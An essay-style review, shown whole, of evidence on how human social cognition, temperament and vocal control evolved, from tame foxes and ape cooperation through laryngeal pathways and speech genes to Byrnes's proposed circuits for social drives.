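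After some 45 generations of selection, Hare and colleagues compared tame kits with kits of the same age from a line not selected for behaviour. The tame kits used human gestures better than the controls and about as well as dog puppies. Both lines seemed equally motivated. This result persuaded Hare that the skill could be a by-product of tameness, and remains the best evidence for the first step of the hypothesis.

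Miklósi and Topál think the breeders may have accidentally selected for the tested behaviour. The breeders had measured tameness by putting a gloved hand into the cage (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*). In the pointing test, a person stretches an arm towards the correct bowl, so a fox that likes human hands will go there whether or not it understands the gesture. Hare and Tomasello's reply did not address this objection. A signal with no hand near either bowl, such as a glance, would be a fairer test.

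A later dispute concerns the foxes' ancestry. Besides being friendly, the tame foxes are known for floppy ears, patchy coats and shorter snouts. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome because many domesticated mammals have some of them. Kathryn Lord and her colleagues pointed out that the founders came from farms rather than the wild and already had some of these traits. *Fear and Foxes* traces part of the foxes' ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had valued foxes that would reproduce in captivity. In the skull comparison, wild and farmed foxes differed more than unselected and tame ones did, which supports Lord.

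The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding the syndrome in the founders cannot disprove that it exists. Dominic Wright and colleagues added that Lord's team had defined it too narrowly, by counting only traits that result directly from selection for tameness. But they doubted that the traits share a genetic cause. Gleeson and Wilson think that domestication disrupts reproduction in similar ways in different species, for example by ending fights between males over mates, and that this alone could produce similar traits.

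Lord's criticism weakens the pointing result less than the claims about ears and snouts, because the control foxes also came from farm stock. But the breeders started with animals that had already adapted to captivity, so the experiment cannot show that selection for tameness would have the same effect on a wild fox, let alone on an ape.

### Tolerance and joint pulling in apes

*Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees* (Melis, Hare and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether temperament limits cooperation in apes. Two chimpanzees could get food from a platform only by pulling ropes at the same time. Pairs that had shared food peacefully beforehand were more likely to cooperate. Successful chimpanzees stopped cooperating when they were given a less tolerant partner, and some that had failed began to succeed with a more tolerant one. The animals' understanding of the task could hardly have changed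 between partners, so this is strong evidence that chimpanzees cooperate less than their understanding would allow.

Bonobos cooperated better than chimpanzees when one animal could easily take all the food. In a 2007 experiment that Hare reviews, even the most experienced chimpanzees failed to cooperate for food piled in one place, while bonobos new to the task succeeded and split the food about equally on average. Hare also reports that the stress hormone cortisol rises in male bonobos about to share a room with food and another male. In male chimpanzees, testosterone rises instead, which may prepare them to compete.

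Yet Hare reports that bonobos are no better than chimpanzees at using human pointing, although they pay more attention to where a person is looking. If tolerance alone released this skill, bonobos should have it. Hare could answer that bonobos are tolerant of each other, whereas breeders selected the foxes for their behaviour towards people. But the hypothesis then has trouble explaining why bonobos have not developed richer communication among themselves.

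A recent study also casts doubt on how much the two apes differ in temperament. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference in aggression between the species, even when counting only acts with physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive, and males were the more frequent targets. The researchers conclude that the results do not support the idea that selection made bonobos less aggressive.

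That conclusion seems too strong for males. Converted from the model's logarithmic scale, the estimated rate of aggression by bonobo males is about half that of chimpanzee males, with a plausible range from one-fifth to one and a third times the chimpanzee rate. The data are therefore compatible with a large reduction or with none. Zoo groups also never meet neighbouring groups, and wild chimpanzees and bonobos differ most in how they behave between groups.

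Studies of wild apes conflict on whether bonobo or chimpanzee males are more aggressive. Bonobo males at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were about three times as aggressive as chimpanzee males at Gombe, in Tanzania. But in a comparison of two other sites, chimpanzee males had more physical fights. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 males, and groups of the same species can differ greatly.

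Tolerance varies in the same way. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) reports that when 16 captive groups were given food, the two species overlapped substantially in how peacefully they ate together. *Bonobos and chimpanzees overlap in sexual behaviour patterns during social tension* (Brooker, Webb and colleagues, 2025) reports that genital contact at tense moments, more often associated with bonobos, also occurs in chimpanzees. In 2026, researchers watched sanctuary apes of both species in the five minutes before a delivery of peanuts. Groups that hugged and touched more were more likely to share the food peacefully, according to *Ape Study Reveals Ancient Roots of Social Bonding* (2026).

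If groups of one species differ this much, experience must account for some of an ape's tolerance. The findings fit the claim that calmer groups cooperate better, but they make bonobos a less convincing example of a species that evolution has made tame.

### Toddlers compared with apes

The best evidence for new social cognition comes from comparing apes with young children. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Tomasello, Hare and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved reasoning about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing tools. Others involved learning from people, communicating with them and working out what they intended.

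| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

A child of that age has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If a larger cortex simply improved learning in general, children should have done better on the physical tests too. The result counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis that humans combine a larger learning system with old drives. It does not rule out the possibility that the cortex matures slowly and shows its general advantage later.

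Temperament could also account for some of the gap between the apes and the children, because an ape that is uneasy with a human experimenter may ignore what the person does. The children also had the advantage of being tested by their own species, and adults had been pointing things out to them for two years. But shyness is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the apes took food and tools from the same kind of experimenter in the physical tests and did as well as the children, or nearly so.

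Differences among children give the hypothesis some support. Hare cites work by Henry Wellman and colleagues in which the least aggressive and most socially reserved children were the earliest to understand that other people can have false beliefs. However, reserved children are not obviously less fearful, and they may understand this earlier simply because they spend more time watching other people.

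### Human self-domestication

The human self-domestication hypothesis applies these ideas to our species. In Hare's version, selection late in human evolution favoured friendliness within the group over aggression. He argues that this widened people's social networks and let inventions spread, which would help explain why elaborate culture became common long after brains had reached nearly their present size.

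The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that humans have unusually little reactive aggression but a lot of proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is an immediate, heated response to a threat or provocation, as when a man punches someone who insults him. Proactive aggression is planned, as in an ambush. Wrangham thinks that planned violence helped to reduce the reactive kind when members of a group joined together to kill a violent bully. This would explain how people can sit peacefully in a crowd of strangers and also organise wars.

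Separating the two kinds of aggression also raises a problem for the emotional reactivity hypothesis, which assumes that fear and aggression declined together. In the *Hit or Run* experiment, which allowed people to avoid a confrontation, those with stronger fear responses were less aggressive towards an opponent who provoked them. *Child and parent behavioral and physiological reactivity to threat and distress* links a fearless temperament in children to more reactive aggression. Selection against hot-headed men might therefore have made people more fearful in some respects.

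Fossil skulls provide one test of self-domestication. Robert Cieri and colleagues (2014) compared 13 skulls of *Homo sapiens* from before 80,000 years ago with 41 from between 38,000 and 10,000 years ago and more than 1,300 recent ones. Brow ridges in the oldest group were 1.5 standard deviations larger than in the middle group and up to three standard deviations larger than in recent people. Faces also became shorter. High testosterone at puberty enlarges the brow and lengthens the face, so the team inferred that testosterone had fallen and tolerance had risen.

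The change in the skulls looks real, but the sample is only 13 individuals, and a face can shrink for reasons unrelated to temperament. Wrangham acknowledges in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* that the apparent domestication syndrome in humans might be a series of separate adaptations. He dates the fall in reactive aggression to the last 300,000 years, whereas Raghanti and Lovejoy put a calmer temperament more than four million years earlier. Both could be right if aggression fell more than once, but a change as recent as the one Wrangham proposes could not have caused most of the growth of the human brain.

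### BAZ1B and the neural crest

Genetic evidence for self-domestication centres on the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that migrate to form much of the face, the pigment cells and parts of the stress system. In 2014, Adam Wilkins, Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that selection for tameness weakens the neural crest. Fewer or slower cells would produce a milder stress response, along with shorter snouts and white patches.

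The gene BAZ1B affects neural crest cells. It lies in the stretch of DNA missing in Williams syndrome, which affects people's faces as well as their friendliness. Matteo Zanella, Alessandro Vitriolo and colleagues (2019) grew neural crest cells from people who lacked this stretch or had an extra copy, then reduced the activity of BAZ1B. They found that the gene affected how the cells formed and migrated, and that it influenced many other genes. The team also compared modern humans with Neanderthals and Denisovans, and found that modern humans had more regulatory changes in BAZ1B and the genes it influences than expected.

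The experiment is good evidence that BAZ1B helps shape the human face, but much weaker evidence about temperament, because cells in a dish don't show social behaviour. The friendliness in Williams syndrome may also come from other missing genes. Rosenfeld, Hekman and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothalamic transcriptome of tame and aggressive silver foxes (Vulpes vulpes)*, cite work linking dogs' sociability towards people to two other genes from the same region, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1.

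The neural crest explanation is disputed. *The taming of the neural crest* reports that most domesticated mammals have only some of the predicted traits. Selection on a neural crest gene may also have favoured a change in the face alone. Even proponents of human self-domestication acknowledge these criticisms, for example in *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*.

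### Where a change in temperament would occur

Part of a change in temperament could occur outside the brain. When an animal is under stress, the hypothalamus releases a hormone called CRF. This makes the pituitary gland, just below it, release ACTH into the blood, and ACTH makes the adrenal glands release cortisol. Tame foxes have less ACTH and cortisol in their blood than aggressive foxes. Yet Rosenfeld and colleagues report that the CRF gene is equally active in the hypothalamus of both lines. The University of Illinois reports that in a comparison of six tame and six aggressive foxes, their pituitaries also contained similar amounts of ACTH. The lines may therefore differ in how readily the pituitary releases ACTH.

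Rosenfeld's team looked for other differences in the hypothalamus of 12 tame and 12 aggressive male foxes and found 70 genes whose activity differed between the two groups. Seven of these also differed, in the same direction, in the prefrontal cortex and the basal forebrain, a region that includes part of the striatum. This shows that selection on temperament can alter the hypothalamus and other brain regions within about 50 generations. The samples mixed all types of cell, and the genes had roles in cell division and immunity as well as in signalling, so the change cannot be traced to a particular drive. The comparison also included no unselected foxes, so it is unclear which line changed.

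Laboratory rats and mice provide a closer link to a known social circuit. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a finding that oxytocin and vasopressin neurons are more densely packed in the medial preoptic area of these animals than in their wild relatives. Dulac's group found the neurons that make isolated mice seek company in the same region. If the higher density makes laboratory animals more sociable, domestication has altered a steering circuit, though the animals' living conditions might also affect the density.

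Comparing the brains of only two fox lines can be misleading. *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression* (Hecht, Kukekova and colleagues, 2021) compares brain scans of 30 male foxes from the tame, aggressive and conventional farm lines. The tame foxes had more grey matter than the conventional ones in parts of the prefrontal cortex, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum, but so did the aggressive foxes, in largely the same places. The extra grey matter in these regions therefore cannot be what makes a fox tame. It might reflect something the two selected lines have in common, such as a stronger response to people, whether friendly or hostile.

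Hecht's team also looked at which regions varied in size together. One pattern, between the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum, differed among the lines in order of tameness. Another, between the prefrontal cortex and the hypothalamus, distinguished both selected lines from the conventional one. These patterns suggest that breeding for behaviour affected how cortical and deeper regions develop together, although size alone cannot establish what the connections between them do.

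The amygdala is another candidate. *Human Amygdala Volumetric Patterns Convergently Evolved in Cooperatively Breeding and Domesticated Species* reports that the lateral nucleus is relatively large in domesticated species and in species whose members help raise one another's young. It proposes that a larger lateral nucleus reduces aggression caused by fear. This is an alternative to Barger's explanation that the human nucleus grew to handle more signals from the cortex, though the samples were small. In either case, the change would be in a learning structure.

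In humans, self-control may matter as much as low reactivity. *Human Social Evolution* argues that selection favoured emotional control rather than reduced aggression, partly on the grounds that human brains grew for most of our evolution, whereas domesticated animals' brains usually shrank. Hare now includes self-control in his account. He cites tests of more than 550 animals from 36 species, which had to resist reaching straight for food inside a transparent tube or searching for it where it had previously been hidden. Species with larger brains tended to do better, and brain size explained up to 70% of the variation among primates. Social group size did not predict performance.

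Hare thinks that humans combine tolerance with restraint, while bonobos are tolerant but have little restraint in social situations. On his account, a calmer temperament came from changes in the hormones and deeper brain structures that drive emotional reactions, while a larger cortex gave people more control over those reactions. A person who stays outwardly calm after an insult could be relying on either. Measuring cortisol and heart rate during provocation would help distinguish them, since someone suppressing anger should still show much of the bodily response.

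## Direct cortical control of the voice

The voice is the best-mapped case for the hypothesis of altered links, because researchers can start from a muscle, or from the patch of cortex that moves it, and follow the fibres in between. Nobody can yet trace a person's control over anger in this way. People laugh and cry using circuits much like those that monkeys use for their calls. Speech seems to depend partly on fibres that run from the cortex straight to the cells controlling the larynx. Humans kept the old system, and the cortex gained new access to the same muscles.

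### Two pathways to the larynx

The vocal folds in the larynx make sound when muscles bring them together and air from the lungs makes them vibrate. The motor neurons for these muscles are in the nucleus ambiguus, a small cluster of cells in the lower brainstem. A call also requires the right breathing and movements of the jaw and tongue. According to *The neural control of singing*, a network of brainstem cells called the reticular formation connects directly to the motor neurons for all these muscles, so it can coordinate a complete vocal pattern.

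Signals for innate calls pass from the anterior cingulate cortex to the periaqueductal grey (a suspected target of von Economo neurons), then to the reticular formation and finally to the motor neurons. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* describes the periaqueductal grey as a gate that collects signals from several regions and triggers particular innate patterns. Stimulating it electrically makes several species call, and damaging it makes monkeys, cats, rats and people mute. A second route from the periaqueductal grey runs through the nucleus retroambiguus, which helps coordinate the larynx with breathing. *Monosynaptic projections from the nucleus retroambiguus region to laryngeal motoneurons* (VanderHorst, Terasawa and Ralston, 2001) examined the connection between this nucleus and the larynx's motor neurons in rhesus monkeys. In people,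 the innate system produces laughter, crying and shrieks of pain.

Speech and song start in the laryngeal motor cortex, the part of the cortex that moves the vocal folds. Its fibres reach the reticular formation, and loops through the basal ganglia and cerebellum adjust its commands. In people, however, some of its fibres bypass the reticular formation and end in the nucleus ambiguus. This direct link could let the cortex adjust single muscles instead of setting off a ready-made pattern. A singer going up a scale, for example, has to change the tension of the vocal folds precisely for each note.

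### Tracing the fibres

In 1958, the anatomist Hans Kuypers described the direct human link from the cortex to the nucleus ambiguus after examining the brains of people who had had strokes. When a stroke destroys neurons in the cortex, their axons degenerate along their whole length, so he could trace them to where they ended. A later team found the same connection. Belyk, Eichert and McGettigan (2021) point out in *A dual larynx motor networks hypothesis* that these strokes damaged large parts of the cortex, so they show little about exactly where the fibres begin.

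Researchers can locate the starting point much more precisely in monkeys. In *Efferent subcortical projections of the laryngeal motorcortex in the rhesus monkey*, Simonyan and Jürgens (2003) exposed the left motor cortex of three anaesthetised monkeys and found sites where stimulation closed the vocal folds. They injected those sites with a tracer that travels along axons to their ends, and examined the brains seven weeks later. In all three animals, the tracer had reached 40 structures below the cortex, including the reticular formation, but it had not reached the nucleus ambiguus, the nucleus retroambiguus or the periaqueductal grey.

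Earlier work by Uwe Jürgens suggested that the pathways were separate. Blocking excitatory signals in the periaqueductal grey stopped the calls that stimulation of the cingulate cortex or hypothalamus normally produces, but did not affect the vocal fold movements that came from the larynx area of the motor cortex.

In people, brain damage can abolish speech but spare emotional sounds. Those who lose the laryngeal motor cortex on both sides can no longer speak or sing. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, cuts the fibres descending from the cortex and abolishes nearly all voluntary movement, but patients may still moan, cry and laugh. Monkeys that lose the laryngeal motor cortex still call normally. Damage to the putamen can slur human speech, but destroying it on both sides in squirrel monkeys did not change their calls.

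Damage to the periaqueductal grey silences speech as well as innate calls, so this separation works in only one direction. *Group and individual variability in speech production networks during delayed auditory feedback* also reports activity there during ordinary fluent speech, but describes the finding as tentative because the region is hard to scan. Speech therefore probably still needs the old system. The new fibres may control what the larynx does once the periaqueductal grey has enabled it to make sound.

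### Whether the direct link is unique to humans

Simonyan and Jürgens proposed that the direct link evolved in the last few million years and helped make speech possible. Tracing experiments had found no such link in squirrel monkeys, tree shrews, cats or rats either. But comparing humans with monkeys cannot establish that the link is that recent, because the monkey lineage split from ours long before the chimpanzee lineage did.

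Apes are the more important comparison, but there is very little evidence about them. Belyk and colleagues describe the direct link as present but sparse in non-human apes, citing a single study. If that is right, the link began to form before the human lineage split off, and only its strength is specific to humans.

Mice complicate the picture further. *Of Mice, Birds, and Men* reports direct fibres from the mouse motor cortex to the vocal motor neurons, though far fewer than in people. Erich Jarvis's group, which found them, therefore thinks that species lie on a continuum, with more direct fibres going with more complex vocal behaviour. The comparison across species fits this only partly:

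| Animals | Direct fibres from cortex to vocal motor neurons | Vocal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Many | Learn speech and song |
| Non-human apes | Sparse | Can learn a few sounds from people |
| Macaques | None found | Mostly simple emotional calls |
| Marmosets | None found | Take turns; adjust loudness, timing and pitch |
| Laboratory mice | Very sparse | Mostly innate calls |
| Songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds | Many | Learn songs or other sounds |

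The birds are good evidence that the link matters for vocal learning, because they evolved it independently of humans, and closely related birds lack it. Marmosets are the main difficulty, because they have more vocal skill than macaques even though researchers have found no direct link in either species.

Besides the direct link, people have two separate larynx areas in each hemisphere, one at either end of the strip of cortex that controls the face and mouth. According to Belyk and colleagues, searches in monkeys, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have found only one, in the premotor cortex, which lies in front of the primary motor cortex and helps prepare movements. In people, stimulating the upper area produces a vowel-like sound, and stimulating the lower one produces a grunt. The upper area lies in the primary motor cortex and appears to be the new one, but nobody knows whether it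 supplies most of the direct fibres. *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds that the human larynx areas have stronger connections with nearby temporal and parietal cortex, which could help people match their own voices to sounds they hear.

The direct link might be a by-product of a larger cortex with more output cells. Belyk and colleagues note that human motor neurons in general, including those for the hands, get a much greater share of their input from the cortex than those of other primates. A second larynx area is harder to explain by size alone. If selection acted specifically on the voice, it might have changed the genes that guide growing axons.

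Boyd, Kuper and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing cortico-motoneuronal projections for vocalization in mice*, tested one such gene, PLXNA1. It makes a receptor that steers growing axons away from some targets, and it is less active in the upper larynx area of human motor cortex than in motor cortex that does not control speech. The team bred mice whose layer 5 neurons, the main output cells of the cortex, lacked the gene. In these mice, cortical fibres in the nucleus ambiguus were about three times as dense as usual, if the team's logarithmic scale is base 2. The number of cortical cells connected to the larynx did not change, so existing cells had probably grown more branches. When the team stimulated the motor cortex, a larynx muscle responded in about half the usual time, but a forelimb muscle responded no faster.

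The effect on the animals' calls was less clear. The team recorded males singing in four situations. With an anaesthetised male present, their songs varied more than those of ordinary mice, but with an anaesthetised female they varied less. With a live female, or only the smell of female urine, the two groups' songs largely overlapped. Boyd and colleagues had written that simpler songs or no change would count against the hypothesis, so these results are at best mixed support. The team also measured how songs varied, not whether mice could imitate a new sound.

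Mouse songs may be a poor test of what the cortex contributes. In *Mice lacking the cerebral cortex develop normal song*, Hammerschmidt, Whelan and colleagues (2015) studied mice born without a hippocampus and large parts of the cortex. They compared the distress calls of 28 pups and the courtship calls of 23 adult males with those of ordinary mice, and found only minor differences. An ordinary mouse therefore does not need its few direct cortical fibres to produce its usual songs, though adding more can evidently affect them.

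### Voluntary calls in monkeys and apes

In *Cortical basis for skilled vocalization*, Cerkevich, Rathelot and Strick (2022) looked for another explanation of marmosets' vocal skill. In macaques and marmosets, they injected rabies virus, which spreads backwards between connected neurons, into the cricothyroid, a larynx muscle that raises vocal pitch. The virus first infected motor neurons in the nucleus ambiguus, then cells elsewhere in the brainstem, and only then the output cells of the cortex. If the cortex were directly connected to those motor neurons, cortical cells would have become infected at the second step.

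In both species, most of the infected cortical cells were outside the primary motor cortex. Marmosets had far more of them than macaques in two premotor areas, one on the side of the hemisphere and one on its inner surface. The side area had 62% as many output cells as the primary motor cortex in marmosets and 25% as many in macaques. For the inner area, the figures were 65% and 33%. Humans use the corresponding areas to shape and order speech sounds.

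The team also injected a hand muscle, to check that marmosets do not simply have larger premotor outputs to every muscle. In marmosets, 94% of the cortical cells controlling this muscle were in the primary motor cortex. Macaques, which are much more skilful with their hands, had a substantial premotor output to it. The more skilful species therefore had more premotor output in both cases, although the detailed counts came from only two animals per species for each muscle.

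The marmoset result weakens the claim that vocal skill requires a direct link, but it doesn't show that speech could do without one, because adjusting the loudness of a call is much easier than copying an unfamiliar word. Cerkevich and colleagues also dispute part of Jürgens's scheme. The virus reached the cingulate motor areas at the same step as the periaqueductal grey, so the cingulate areas must have a shorter route to the larynx that bypasses the periaqueductal grey. The longer route may also exist, but the two pathways look less separate than in most diagrams.

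Macaques can learn to call on demand, with difficulty. Coudé, Ferrari and colleagues (2011) trained two of them to coo and recorded from neurons in their premotor cortex (*Neurons Controlling Voluntary Vocalization in the Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex*). Some neurons fired during the trained coos but not during spontaneous ones, and about two-thirds of these began to fire before the sound started. The cortex can therefore help control when a monkey calls, even though a monkey has little control over how the call sounds.

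Apes have somewhat more control over their voices. Captive apes can learn some new sounds from people, and some chimpanzees have learned attention-getting noises from one another, but Belyk and colleagues report little evidence of such learning in the wild. The apes' limited success is consistent with a sparse direct link from the cortex, though it may also reflect how little they gain from imitating sounds.

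The vocal tract is probably not the main obstacle to speech in monkeys. Models suggest that the macaque mouth and throat could form several distinct vowels, and Cerkevich and colleagues cite work that rules out the mechanics of the larynx as the explanation for humans' greater vocal skill. A monkey with a human brain would probably sound odd, but people could learn to understand it.

### The singing mouse

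Alston's singing mouse, a small Central American rodent, is useful for studying how a new vocal behaviour can evolve. Like laboratory mice, it makes quiet ultrasonic calls, but it also sings loud songs that people can hear. Two mice will take turns singing, somewhat as people do in conversation. Inactivating or cooling part of the motor cortex disrupts this exchange. Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal scaling of motor cortical dynamics reveals hierarchical control of vocal production*, conclude that the motor cortex controls the song's timing, while structures below the cortex produce the notes.

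Isko, Harpole and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expansion of motor cortical projections in a singing mouse*, compared the wiring of this part of the cortex in singing mice and laboratory mice. They gave each neuron a unique RNA barcode, which spread along its axon, and then looked for the barcodes in other regions. The method let them map more than 76,000 neurons, though only about 5,000 of them came from singing mice. An earlier version of the paper, *Selective expansion of motor cortical projections in the evolution of vocal novelty* (2024), gives the main figures:

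| Neurons in the motor cortex | Laboratory mouse | Singing mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem-projecting cells that reach the periaqueductal grey | 12% | 40% |
| Cells projecting within the cortex and striatum that reach auditory cortex | 5% | 14% |

The other nine connections the team tested did not differ significantly. The singing mouse's motor cortex was no larger and had no new targets. The statistical evidence is moderate, with a *p* of 0.03 for each of the two differences. If the 11 tests were independent, chance would produce at least two results that strong about 4% of the time. But both target regions are known to matter for vocal communication, and the team had not chosen them for that reason, so coincidence is less likely.

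Singing mice have also kept the older vocal system. Zheng, Harpole and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal repertoire expansion in singing mice by co-opting a conserved midbrain circuit*, found that the mice use the same part of the periaqueductal grey to produce songs and ultrasonic calls. As the team silenced its output, songs became quieter and shorter. The extra cortical fibres in these mice thus lead to the periaqueductal grey, whereas the direct human fibres bypass it. Evolution can evidently give the cortex more influence over the voice in more than one way.

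Without an outgroup, it is unclear whether singing mice gained fibres or laboratory mice lost them in the roughly 25 million years since the two lineages separated. Singing mice also do not appear to learn their songs. *Vocal Ontogeny in Neotropical Singing Mice (Scotinomys)* reports that they make the basic sound of the adult song from birth. Their extra fibres accompany a new way of taking turns, but not the ability to imitate sounds, which speech requires.

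### FOXP2 and NOVA1

FOXP2, the better known of the two human genes that alter mouse calls, controls the activity of other genes. Its protein differs between humans and chimpanzees by two amino acids. People who inherit a damaged copy of the gene have severe speech problems, which led to hopes that these two changes had made speech possible. But Neanderthals and Denisovans had both changes too, and surveys of diverse human populations have found no sign of recent selection on the gene.

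When researchers gave mice the human version of the *FOXP2* gene, the pups called as often as usual but at different pitches. One team found very little change in adults, while another found changes under more natural conditions. *FOXP2*, a review of the gene, reports that the mice also had less dopamine and longer dendrites on neurons in the striatum. This suggests that the human version affects how movements are learned, and thus the learning subsystem. It does not explain why dopamine fibres are denser in the human striatum, since the mice had less dopamine.

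Mice with a harmful FOXP2 mutation found in people with speech problems put their calls in simpler or altered sequences. *A Foxp2 Mutation Implicated in Human Speech Deficits Alters Sequencing* reports that the cells of their laryngeal motor cortex were also out of their usual position. This shows that the circuit needs a working FOXP2 gene, but it is not evidence that the two human changes to the gene improved the circuit.

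NOVA1 controls how cells splice RNA before making proteins. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) studied a change of one amino acid in NOVA1 that Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. The human version appeared in all but six of 650,058 sequences from living people. Mice with this version developed normally, and their NOVA1 protein attached to RNA about as strongly as before, but they spliced the RNA of some genes differently. These included four of the 22 genes that databases link to vocal behaviour, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

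The number of calls did not change significantly, but pups with the human version made a larger share of their pitch-jumping calls at high pitch. In adult males with the human version, some long, simple calls were lower in pitch, and the highest calls with pitch jumps varied more in pitch. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pup. The mice moved and remembered locations normally, so the effect on calls was probably not part of a general impairment.

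NOVA1 is most active in the midbrain, especially the periaqueductal grey, so the human change might have altered the old pathway rather than the cortex's access to it. But the gene is also active in the cortex, and Tajima and colleagues could not tell which region caused the difference. They found some evidence that selection favoured the human version, though the test that gave a *p* of 0.019 was one of several. Even if it did, the benefit need not have been vocal, because NOVA1 affects synapses throughout the brain. Neither gene has been shown to cause the direct link from the cortex to the larynx.

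### What makes an animal call

More precise control of the larynx would be of little use to an animal with no motivation to call. In mice, that motivation comes partly from the hypothalamus. Michael, Goffinet and colleagues (2020), in *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization*, activated neurons that run from the preoptic area to the periaqueductal grey, and the mice called even without any sign of another mouse. Activating certain neurons in the amygdala briefly stopped the calls. The preoptic area also contains the neurons that make isolated mice seek company, so a wish for contact could trigger calls through this old pathway.

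People use their voices to tell others things that bring the speaker no immediate reward. A man may warn a stranger about a broken step or correct a child's grammar. The direct link from the cortex helps him form the words, but it does not explain why he wants the other person to know. Songbirds also have a direct link, and they use it mainly to attract mates and defend territory.

People are also motivated to communicate without using their voices. Deaf people converse fully in sign languages, and locked-in patients who can move only their eyes will spell out messages one letter at a time. New wiring between the cortex and brainstem can therefore explain much of how people came to speak, but it leaves open why they are so motivated to communicate.

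## Whether old drives and a larger world model can produce new social motives

A person might want to warn a stranger about a broken step without having any drive that chimpanzees lack. Her world model, meaning her learned concepts and predictions about her surroundings, other people and herself, includes many things that no chimpanzee can think about. If an old drive can become attached to those things, a larger cortex could have given people new motives as well as new skills.

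The argument builds on Byrnes's division between circuits that learn and circuits that supply drives. It has three premises:

1. People learn social concepts, such as "insult" or "good reputation", during their lives.
2. Drives cannot respond to these concepts directly.
3. Learned predictors, Byrnes's Thought Assessors, let these concepts set off innate responses.

If all three are true, a richer world model can give an old drive new objects.

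Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see about 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector picks out something motherlike during those hours and trains a predictor on its exact appearance. The predictor then stops learning, and an innate drive rewards the gosling for staying near whatever the predictor recognises. Two goslings with the same drive can therefore want to stay near different things. Byrnes offers this as an exercise, not as a tested account of imprinting.

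Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people keep wanting a new object only if it keeps producing reward. He thinks thoughts alone can produce reward or displeasure. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts her eyes is still afraid, because the thought of the spider sets off an unpleasant signal. If only the sight of it did so, she would soon learn to end the fear by shutting her eyes. In the same way, a person can enjoy a friend's good opinion when the friend is far away.

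### Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit

Byrnes describes a possible social drive in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose Ana sees Ben, who is miserable. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face and switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Byrnes guesses that the cells for this signal are in the medial preoptic area, which also contains the neurons that make isolated mice seek company.

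The signal briefly turns Ana's attention away from her own body. The parts of her cortex that usually represent how she feels can then represent Ben's misery, which fits the scene. This activates a predictor that learned to recognise misery from her own experience. Because the other-person signal is on, her steering subsystem treats the misery as Ben's. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and does not necessarily make Ana feel sorry for Ben.

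The predictor must not learn during that moment. If it did, it would register an error because Ana herself is not miserable, and after enough errors it would stop responding to other people's misery. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while she attends to her own body.

What Ana feels next depends on two other signals. One represents how much she sees Ben as a friend or an enemy. If he is a friend, his pleasure is rewarding and his misery unpleasant, which makes her compassionate. If he is an enemy, these reactions reverse and she feels spite. The other signal is arousal, which rises when an encounter seems important and strengthens either reaction. Byrnes thinks arousal depends mainly on the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brainstem.

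Byrnes argues that this circuit, without any added parts, also produces a wish to be admired. It responds most strongly when Ben looks Ana in the eye, turns to face her or calls her name, and at those moments he is usually thinking about her. So Ana is rewarded mostly when he feels good while thinking about her, and she comes to want this. *Social drives 1* calls this "approval reward", to distinguish it from the "sympathy reward" of seeing a friend happy. Byrnes traces much of status-seeking and norm-following to approval reward. He suspects that people give themselves small doses of it thousands of times a day by imagining how others see them.

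The same circuit could make one person kind and another vain. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would mostly learn to want approval. Byrnes once thought that people want admiration mainly from those they admire. He now thinks this desire depends more on how important the encounter feels, which would explain why people care about the opinion of a boss they only mildly like.

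Byrnes calls the two-subsystem picture "rock-solid in my mind", along with the innate detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and transient empathetic simulation. He is least sure of the compassion/spite circuit, the part of the theory that matters most to human social life, and calls it "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the friend-or-enemy cells. Byrnes suspects that they are among the hundreds of small hypothalamic cell groups that nobody has studied, and says that humans and rodents may or may not be alike in this respect.

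### A toy calculation

Byrnes draws the circuit without numbers, but a simple formula shows how changing the world model would differ from changing the drive. Let the reward from one other person be *R* = *A* × *F* × *P*, where *A* is arousal, *F* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and *P* is the pleasure the other person seems to feel. The formula leaves out some of what Byrnes describes, such as very high arousal being unpleasant in itself.

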